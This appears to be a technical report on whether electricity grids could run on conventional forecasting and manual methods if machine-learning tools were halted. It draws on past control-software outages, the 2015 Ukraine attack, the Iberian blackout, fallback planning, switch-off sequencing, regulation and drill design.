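FirstEnergy's alarms had been out for 112 minutes when the cascade began, only 10 minutes longer than the Texas outage in 2016. ERCOT knew at once that its software had failed and told everyone who depended on it. FirstEnergy's operators trusted screens that were missing alarms and discounted phone calls from neighbouring control rooms and power plants that reported trouble. The task force estimated that disconnecting about 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 p.m. could have prevented the cascade. That is about 2.4% of the load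 eventually lost, but operators would have had to know about the danger to do it.

Texas also had an easier problem, since there is no report of it losing a series of major lines during its outage. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that awareness alone made the difference, but it suggests that the length of a software outage is a poor measure of its danger.

An announced halt to machine learning would be more like the Texas outage, because operators would know which tools had stopped. The Ohio failure is a closer match for a single learned model failing silently, such as a demand forecast that freezes at yesterday's values while the screen keeps refreshing, or an alarm summary that leaves out the important alarm. False forecasts of zero output caused similar trouble in Australia in August 2025, because the dispatch software treated them as real.

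Control rooms have since developed backup methods for checking the grid. Calhoun and Thiry (2021), in *Real-time Assessments*, summarize a review of nine North American control rooms by FERC, NERC and the regional reliability organizations. Calhoun and Thiry advise operators to decide beforehand when to abandon a failed tool and start a backup assessment, for example after 10 or 15 minutes. They also ask how an operator would recognize stale data, and whether the regional coordinator has the operator's entire network model.

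A time limit helps only after somebody notices the failure, and detection is still a weak point. NERC found that in several Canadian events in 2019 and 2020, operators learned late that their EMS had a problem because alarms were badly configured.

### Manual operation in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of computers at three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that connected substations to the control rooms, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within about six hours.

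Restoring the control systems took much longer. A US government alert published two months after the attack reported that the companies' operations were still constrained. Ukraine is therefore the longest example here of people doing the work of control software manually.

The attack is limited evidence about a large transmission grid, because these companies distributed power locally while a separate national operator continued to balance production and demand. The substations also still had breakers that people could work by hand, and the companies had staff who knew how to do it. A utility that has automated its substations and reduced its field crews might need longer to restore power.

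The comparison with a machine-learning halt is also limited, because a full halt would leave SCADA and remote control working, so nobody would have to drive to a substation to close a breaker. The recovery times are more relevant. Restoring power to customers took hours, but restoring the systems took months, and an organization planning for a halt should expect a similar gap between finding a workable substitute and returning to normal.

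### How long people could replace SCADA

The attack prompted US authorities to ask whether American utilities could recover from a blackout without their control software. In 2017, FERC and NERC published a study of eight utilities. All eight expected they could carry out their restoration plans without SCADA or an EMS, though more slowly and with more people.

Restoration begins with generators that can start without outside power. Crews use them to energize nearby lines, start other plants and reconnect customers a little at a time. This forms islands that operators later join. None of the eight utilities needed SCADA or an EMS to start these generators or connect the islands. Plant staff can control frequency with their own equipment, using one generator in each island to hold it steady. State estimation isn't needed early on because engineers have already studied the main restoration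 steps offline.

Coordination is the difficult part. Field crews would have to report voltages and coordinate switching by telephone, and reconnecting customers would take many more calls than usual. The utilities worried that mobile networks would be overloaded and that satellite phones would have too little bandwidth. Some utilities might keep islands separate for longer so that a second failure would black out a smaller area. Because restoring power would take longer, FERC recommends equipping key substations with power supplies that outlast the usual batteries.

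These findings are probably more optimistic than those from a random sample would be. The study team chose utilities with major responsibilities that it regarded as competent, and looked for ones with experience of blackouts or severe weather. The team visited the utilities and examined their plans, but nobody tested the plans by restoring a blacked-out grid without SCADA.

An industry group, the North American Transmission Forum, examined a harsher case in which several regions lose every EMS and SCADA system for several days. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System and Supervisory Control* (2017) calls its proposed response a "spare tire", meaning a limited substitute that keeps the grid running until repairs are finished. A small survey ranked 11 capabilities by their importance in such an emergency:

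| Rank | Capability |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Voice communication outside and inside the company |
| 3 | Calculating the area control error |
| 4 | Frequency readings |
| 5 | Monitoring and controlling the transmission system |
| 6 | Generation dispatch and automatic generation control |
| 7 | Sending people to substations in place of SCADA equipment |
| 8 | State estimation and contingency analysis |
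| 9 | Scheduling power exchanges with neighbours |
| 10 | Offline network studies |
| 11 | Load and wind forecasting |

At least half the respondents had more than two layers of backup for the top four. FERC also found that some utilities had separate programs that could calculate the area control error from backup data links.

Forecasting, the main use of machine learning on grids, ranked last in the survey. That supports the view that losing machine learning would be less urgent than losing telephones or frequency readings. But the survey dates from 2017, when most grids had less wind and solar power, and it covered an emergency in which operators had lost nearly everything else. If the emergency lasted several days, operators would still have to decide each afternoon which plants to start for the next morning, so forecasting would become more important.

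NATF warns that people, trucks and telephones can't replace SCADA indefinitely. As a rough example, suppose a utility wants one person around the clock at each of its 200 important substations. At about five employees per post, it would need about 1,000 people. SCADA collects readings every few seconds. If each person on duty phoned in the same readings every 15 minutes and a call took one minute, the control room would receive 800 calls an hour and need at least 14 people to answer them.

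One utility in FERC's study had a more economical plan. It would staff a set of base substations continuously, send crews from them to inspect others along fixed routes, and visit the rest only when there was a reason. If the utility in the example staffed 30 bases and ran 20 two-person crews, it would need about 350 people. But each crew would have eight or nine substations to visit, and at half an hour each, including driving, some readings would be more than four hours old. Readings that old might be good enough on a mild night, but they would be dangerous when lines were close to their limits.

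Utilities would also need many of the same people to repair storm damage or restore the failed computers. NATF concludes that manual operation would become harder to sustain over time and that utilities' procedures might not cover such a long emergency in detail.

A full halt to machine learning would put much less strain on field crews, because SCADA would still work. Utilities would instead run short of people who can prepare a demand forecast, check a wind forecast and adjust reserves every day, and there are fewer of them than field crews to begin with. Keeping one qualified person at a forecasting desk at all times takes about five people, so a utility with only two could cover the first weekend but not the first month.

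### Nine days without a normal market in Australia

Australia's market disruption in June 2022 lasted longer than the EMS outages, but the market operator, AEMO, still had its software. Coal-plant outages, expensive fuel and cold weather had pushed up wholesale prices until the rules capped them at A$300 per MWh. Some generators couldn't cover their fuel costs at that price and withdrew their offers. AEMO then had to order plants to run, and by 15 June it was relying on these orders for about 5,000 MW.

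AEMO suspended the spot market across eastern and southern Australia at 2:05 p.m. that day and formally restored it at 2 p.m. on 24 June, nine days later. The power stayed on during the suspension, while AEMO set prices under a fixed schedule. Generators could claim compensation if those prices didn't cover their costs, and electricity customers ultimately pay for such compensation through their retailers. The total compensation still needs to be confirmed from AEMO's final settlement figures.

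The suspension shows that a large grid can run for more than a week without normal market prices, but not that it can run without forecasts or solvers, because AEMO continued to use both. It most closely resembles a halt in which traders and battery owners lose their learned forecasts and submit poor bids, or none. An operator could then issue direct orders, as AEMO did. But having to issue thousands of megawatts of orders by hand was one of the reasons AEMO gave for suspending the market, so this method has limits even when the control-room software works.

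The overnight failure of AEMO's wind and solar dispatch forecasts in March 2025 is more direct evidence of what happens when a grid operator loses its forecasts, though AEMO's other software kept working.

### Did AI tools fail in the Iberian blackout?

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the blackout as a failure of AI as well as of the grid. It says that AI systems meant to support forecasting and stability gave no early warning and became "effectively unresponsive" when operators needed them most. If that were right, it would be important evidence about how much grids already depend on machine learning.

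The official investigations instead describe a voltage problem. A Spanish government committee reported in June 2025 that the grid didn't have enough ability to control voltage that day. The system operator had scheduled fewer conventional plants to control voltage than on other recent days, and some of those plants absorbed less reactive power (the part of alternating-current power that raises or lowers voltage) than they should have. A timeline published in October 2025 by an ENTSO-E expert panel also describes rising voltage and generators disconnecting, which raised the voltage further until the grid collapsed. Neither investigation lists a failed AI tool as a cause.

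Xiao and colleagues also get the order of events wrong. They write that the loss of about 15,000 MW of generation within five seconds triggered the blackout. In the official timeline, that loss was the collapse itself, which came after voltage had started rising and smaller amounts of generation had disconnected.

The paper's sources don't support the claim about AI either. For the blackout, Xiao and colleagues cite an article on its effects on Portugal's health service, a general article on blackouts and a market research commentary, but no official investigation. For one technical detail of the 2025 event, they cite a paper published in 2022. They don't name an AI tool or the control room that used it, and they cite no record of what the tool did.

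Operators in Spain may well have had machine-learning forecasts that gave no warning. But a forecast of demand or solar output isn't designed to detect a voltage problem that develops within minutes, so the lack of a warning wouldn't be a malfunction. The final report from ENTSO-E's panel, due in early 2026, is the place to check for any finding about control-room tools. The two 2025 reports don't support the claim, and the blackout shows very little about what would happen if machine learning stopped.

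The restoration is more informative. Operators restored Portugal's transmission grid shortly after midnight and Spain's by about 4 a.m., less than 16 hours after the collapse. They had working control rooms and help from neighbouring grids, so conditions were more favourable than in the case FERC studied.

### Which losses grids have survived

| Event | What stopped | How long | Customers cut off |
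|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2018–2020 | One or more EMS functions | Median of about an hour | None in 220 events |
| Texas, 2016 | The whole EMS, then part of it | 102 minutes | None reported |
| Ohio, 2003 | Alarms, and the regional state estimator | 112 minutes before the cascade | About 50 million people |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Remote control of substations | At least two months of constrained operation | About 225,000, for up to six hours |
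| Australia, 2022 | Normal market pricing | Nine days | None |
| Australia, 2025 | Wind and solar dispatch forecasts | 17 hours 40 minutes | None reported |

Grids have repeatedly run without an EMS for an hour or two when operators knew about the failure, the network was intact and generators could hold or adjust their output. In the Ukrainian case, manual work replaced remote control for much longer, but only on local networks. The main warning is Ohio, where operators lost their alarms without knowing it while lines were failing.

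In the first few hours, a full halt to machine learning would take away less than most of these failures did. Operators would still have SCADA, alarms, contingency analysis and a dispatch solver, and that day's schedule would already be in place. An operator that can run the grid for an hour without its EMS should therefore be able to run it through the first hour of an announced halt, unless learned software controls equipment directly or a large amount of data-centre load disappears at the same time.

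There is much less evidence about the second day onwards, when operators would have to start plants and set reserves using fallback forecasts. Operators did this for decades before they adopted neural networks, but mostly with far less wind and solar power. No event in the table involved a modern grid running for weeks on conventional forecasts alone, so estimates for that period have to rely on calculated forecast errors and reserves until an operator runs a trial.

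## Preparing and testing a return to conventional methods

Each operator has to test for itself whether its grid could run on conventional forecasts. Preparing properly takes about a year, mainly because the operator has to compare conventional and machine-learning forecasts in every season. The operator ranks its uses of machine learning, runs a conventional model alongside each critical one, stores on site what the conventional model needs, and names the people who will take over. It then decides the order of steps for switching off machine learning, starting with raising reserves and lowering transfer limits, and rehearses the whole procedure.

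### Ranking each use

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, offers a way to rank the entries in an inventory. It was written for British financial firms, whose regulators expect important services to continue through severe disruptions. Each use of AI is either critical or not, and falls into one of three classes:

- **Substitutable:** another model or supplier could take over in an acceptable time.
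- **Degradable:** the service could continue with a simpler or manual method.
- **Irreducible:** nothing could replace the model.

Irreducible critical uses go in Tier 1, and the firm should try to build replacements for them. Other critical uses go in Tier 2, and the firm has to rehearse their fallbacks. Less critical uses go in Tiers 3 and 4.

Grid operators would need to change Shelby's rule that a critical use belongs in Tier 2 if another supplier's model could replace the current one. The rule makes sense for a bank whose supplier has failed, but a full halt to machine learning would stop both suppliers' models. An operator with two competing neural networks for wind forecasting and no conventional method should therefore put wind forecasting in Tier 1.

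It also helps to rank each use of machine learning twice, once by how much it matters on the first day of a halt and once by how much it matters over the first month. Losing the software that sorts inspection photos hardly matters on the first day, but unexamined defects build up over the following weeks.

Shelby's main argument is that a fallback is not a control if a firm has documented it but not resourced it. Human oversight counts only if the firm has staff for the manual method who can still do the work without AI and who practise it often enough. In one of the paper's examples, a payments firm replaces its rule-based monitoring with a learned model and then retires the rules, so it no longer has a fallback, though its records may still list one.

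The argument rests on invented examples rather than records of failures, but it applies well to grids. Ukraine's manual recovery in 2015 depended on trained crews. A fallback may even cost less for a grid than for a bank, because a bank that loses its AI customer-service assistant needs enough people to answer every call, while one forecasting desk can serve a whole region. Grid operators are more likely to lack practice than staff.

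The comparison is weaker for time limits. Financial firms set a maximum tolerable disruption for each service, usually as a length of time. A grid can't stop balancing for even a minute, so its limit should be the largest forecast error, in megawatts, that its reserves can absorb. Shelby also wants limits on how wrong a model may be while it is still running. Grids need those too, as the false forecasts of zero in Australia showed.

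### Running a conventional model in parallel

For each critical use, the conventional model should run every day on the same timetable as the learned one, with its results saved before anyone knows the outcome. It also needs inputs that don't rely on machine learning. If a regression takes its temperatures from an AI weather model, the comparison will make the fallback look better than it is.

A month of running both methods in parallel is too short. Suppose the learned demand forecast has an average error of 2.0% and the conventional one 2.6%, and the daily gap between them has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. If the days are independent, 30 days of data would place the true gap between about 0.2 and 1.0 points. A year would narrow that range to between 0.5 and 0.7. Even then, the worst 1% of the year is only 88 hours, and two or three storms could account for all of them.

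Even when nothing has been halted, the second forecast can help reveal that a learned model has frozen or drifted. If the difference between the two forecasts is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 500 MW, an alarm set at 1,000 MW would sound by chance in about 400 hours a year. At 1,500 MW it would sound in about 24, but it would miss smaller faults. Dai and colleagues recommend setting such thresholds by weighing missed faults and slow detection against false alarms and the work of reviewing them.

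They also recommend responding more strongly the longer a problem lasts. On a grid, one alarm could prompt the forecaster to check both forecasts. After three alarms in a row, the dispatch solver could switch to the conventional forecast. If the gap were still there the next morning, the shift manager might have to approve any schedule based on the learned model.

### Data, licences and settings

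The conventional model has to work when suppliers' servers are unreachable, so its data and software belong on the operator's own computers. Storage is rarely an obstacle. Ten years of hourly records for ten zones, with 20 measurements each, come to about 17.5 million numbers, or roughly 140 megabytes. The operator should store:

- past load, weather readings and the weather forecasts available at the time
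- the conventional model's program, coefficients and recorded errors
- power curves, installed solar capacity and the latest readings from sample sites
- tables of line ratings and fixed settings for every device that contains a learned model
- installation files, and licences that don't need to contact the supplier

The operator can't store live weather forecasts in advance, so it needs a direct feed from an agency that runs a physics-based model, and a second feed if possible.

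Many of the remaining problems are contractual. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) advises infrastructure owners to ask whether a product can run on site without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud, to specify when AI features can be disabled, and to keep control over disabling them. Owners can get these terms much more easily before signing a contract than during an emergency.

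Once a year, someone who didn't build the fallback should install it on an empty computer and produce tomorrow's forecast from the stored files. This would reveal a missing password or an expired licence. If an AI coding assistant wrote the program, someone on staff also has to be able to repair it without that assistant.

### Who takes over, and whether they still can

Each critical function needs a named person for every shift, plus a deputy. The plan should also name the person who can order the halt, because a night-shift operator may hesitate to switch off an expensive forecasting system without permission.

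NERC's 2024 white paper asks whether operators would understand the system well enough if the tool suddenly failed, which is a useful test of whether staff are ready. Operators who say yes may be overconfident, so specific questions work better. An assessor could hide the learned forecasts and ask an operator to estimate tomorrow's evening peak, name the line most likely to overload, and say how much reserve to hold if the wind forecast is uncertain. The assessor can check the answers the next day.

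CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Its guidance gives no measurements of that loss, and there is little direct evidence from control rooms. In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed only 15 Nordic grid operators, who regarded automation as essential but raised concerns about reliability, stress and skill requirements. The questionnaire covered attitudes, so it can't show whether anyone's skills have declined.

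Aviation has better evidence. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

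The study is small, and forecasting tomorrow's wind is different from flying. But if the pattern carries over, operators will remember how to enter a forecast by hand long after they lose the ability to tell when it is wrong. Training should therefore concentrate on judgement. One quick exercise is for the forecaster on duty to make a forecast before looking at the machine-learning one. If a team of five took turns doing this once a week, each person would make about ten scored forecasts a year.

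CISA also suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and to know what to do if the outputs are invalid. For example, staff could compare a solar forecast with readings from a few metered sites.

### The order of switching off

Operators should raise reserves and lower transfer limits (the most power they allow over a line or group of lines) before they switch off any forecast. They have to schedule extra reserve from slow plants the day before. Lowering limits also takes time. Suppose a line is carrying 1,400 MW under a dynamic rating of 1,490 MW, and its ambient-adjusted rating is 1,250 MW. Switching to the lower rating at once would overload the line by 150 MW. With the shift factors of 0.4 and 0.1 from the earlier example, operators would have to move 500 MW of generation between plants to relieve the overload, which takes 50 minutes if each plant can change its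 output by 10 MW a minute.

The two precautions can conflict, because lower line limits can keep reserve power from reaching customers. If a plant holds 400 MW of reserve behind a line with only 250 MW of room, 150 MW of it can't be delivered. The operator should work out the lower limits first, then choose reserve that can be delivered within them.

Operators can then switch off the forecasts one at a time, a day apart. The reserve figures below are for the invented grid with moderate wind and solar power, under the three-sigma rule.

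| Stage | What the operator does | Reserve held | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | Schedules plants using the conventional demand forecast and lower transfer limits | 4,040 MW | Enough plants confirm that they can run |
| Day 1 | Switches off learned reserve setting, solver shortcuts and the demand forecast | 4,040 MW | The solver finishes on time |
| Day 2 | Switches off the solar forecast | 4,510 MW | Errors stay within the planned range |
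| Day 3 | Switches off the wind forecast | 5,100 MW | Errors stay within the planned range |
| Day 4 onwards | Switches off assistants, alarm summaries and maintenance models | 5,100 MW | Staff keep up with alarms and inspections |
| Last | Returns learned controllers to fixed settings, one site at a time | 5,100 MW | Each device holds its setting |

The operator switches off the wind forecast last of the three because losing it requires the most additional reserve, 590 MW. The operator switches off learned reserve setting early because it would otherwise keep setting reserves to suit the old forecasts. At each stage, the operator should switch off only the model's output and leave the program installed.

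The reason for the halt can reverse this sequence. If the operator suspects that an attacker has tampered with its models, or that they are behaving dangerously, it should switch off the learned controllers first because they can act before anyone notices. If the halt order also covers data centres, their load needs a separate staged reduction.

Sometimes a halt will come without notice. The operator would then have to buy reserve from fast plants and batteries, cut exports where its agreements allow, and postpone planned maintenance. Unless the models are suspect, it can also keep using the last forecasts they produced before the halt. An existing forecast for the next day could save staff from improvising one that afternoon.

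### What the rules require

In North America, the closest legal duty covers the loss of a control centre. NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, standard EOP-008-2, requires system operators to have a backup that can take over fully within two hours and to test it every year for at least two continuous hours. FERC, the US regulator, approved the standard in *Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards* (2018). It took effect on 1 April 2019, according to the timetable in Mondaq's *FERC Adopts Updated Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards*. The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards*, a list with entries as recent as August 2026, includes the same version.

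An operator could pass this test every year and still be unprepared for a halt to machine learning. The backup centre may run the same learned models as the main one. Under the standard, the two centres must not depend on each other, but both could rely on the same forecasting company. A two-hour test can also end before anyone has to prepare the next day's schedule.

The standard is still a good template. It requires a written plan that states who decides to switch, what each person does and whom to notify, with a copy at both sites. The operator must review the plan every year and update it within 60 days of a relevant change. Covering learned models in this plan would probably be easier than writing a separate one, which staff might not read.

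The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. People overseeing such a system must be able to bring it to a safe stop. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to make systems robust, but it doesn't require operators to keep a method that works without machine learning. An ordinary demand forecast may not count as a safety component.

These high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Shelby reports that a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for this group of systems, and that the change still needed formal adoption in July. Operators should check the final date but have little reason to wait until then.

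The voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners comes closest to describing a real fallback. It calls for failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, and for thresholds for when to use them. It also advises operators to cover AI failures in their existing safety and incident plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI system. It leaves operators to set the thresholds and decide how long the replacement has to last.

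### A drill on a windy spring day

A drill can test these preparations together. Staff should first practise in a training simulator using conditions from a past day. Spring is a good time for the drill because demand is low, so wind and solar supply a large share of it, and some plants and lines are out for maintenance. The operator would choose a six-week period in advance and start the drill when physics-based forecasts show strong, changeable wind for the next day.

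The drill withholds all learned forecasts for 24 hours of operation, from midnight to midnight. Operators should lose access to the forecasts for the test day at about 10 a.m. on the previous day, 38 hours before the drill ends. Otherwise, they would start with a schedule that the learned models had helped to make. A separate team can prepare the schedule for the day after the test.

During the drill, the learned models keep running, but the operators on shift can't see their forecasts. A safety officer from outside the shift watches the forecasts and can end the drill at any time. The control room holds the full 5,100 MW of reserve, which makes the drill expensive if reserve prices are high.

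No published drill sets pass marks for such a test. These are proposals for the invented grid, whose largest plant produces 1,100 MW:

| Measure | Pass mark | When to end the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Net-load forecast error | Average of 2,000 MW or less | Any hour above 4,000 MW |
| Reserve shortfall | At least 1,100 MW unused at all times | Staff expect less than 1,100 MW within the hour |
| Line overloads | None lasting 15 minutes | Any that could cause cascading outages |
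| Operator workload | Every forecast on time, and ratings no more than 20 points above a normal shift | A missed serious alarm |

For the workload score, staff rate their effort from 0 to 100 every two hours, and the assessor compares the average with ratings from a similar shift. Overloads include those that contingency analysis predicts.

The pass mark for forecast error is deliberately loose because a single day's error can easily exceed the average over many days, which should be about 1,360 MW if the fallback performs as planned. Errors in neighbouring hours tend to be similar, so 24 hourly errors may be only as informative as four independent ones. On that assumption, a fallback that works as planned would pass about nine times in ten.

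Even a poor fallback, with errors twice as large as planned, would pass on about one day in four. The year of parallel running therefore gives much better evidence of accuracy. The drill is better for testing whether people can produce the forecasts on time, agree on reserves and notice a mistake while doing the rest of their work.

After the drill, operators should fix the specific cause of each failure and test again. For example, if the forecast was late because only one person knew the password, a larger reserve wouldn't solve the problem.

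### How a pass can mislead

The data may still include output from learned models even after the operator has hidden its own. A vendor's wind forecast might use a neural network to correct the weather model, or a wind farm might send its own learned forecast. On the invented grid, this could keep the wind error at 900 MW when it would otherwise rise to 1,200 MW. The operator would then conclude that it needs 4,510 MW of reserve, but a real halt would require 5,100 MW. To prevent this, the assessor should trace every input used on the day and replace any that can't be confirmed as conventional.

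Market prices can also reveal information during the drill. Traders will still have their machine-learning forecasts, so their bids will reflect them, and the control room might infer from a sharp fall in day-ahead prices that strong wind is expected. Hiding prices from the forecasting desk would solve this problem, but traders would still balance their own positions better than they could in a full halt, leaving the operator with smaller imbalances to correct.

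Any method looks good in mild or steady weather. If the hidden forecasts were also far more accurate than usual, the day was easy and the operator should repeat the drill. A steady wind can be easy to forecast even when it is strong, so the test day should include a large rise or fall in output.

Managers will be tempted to put their best forecaster on duty, so the assessor should pick staff at random from the normal rota. Even then, staff may be calmer than in a real halt because they know a safety officer is watching the real forecasts. A 24-hour drill is also too short to show whether a small team could keep going for a month. An operator that passes could extend the next drill to a week, including a weekend.

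A spring drill also reveals little about operating in record heat or cold. Withholding good forecasts from a live control room on such a day would put customers at risk, so it is safer to use a simulator. The operator can replay its worst past days using only the weather forecasts available at the time, with staff who don't know which day they have been given. The replays should include at least one day when the learned forecasts failed, because the fallback may do better on that day and staff need practice in deciding which forecast to trust.
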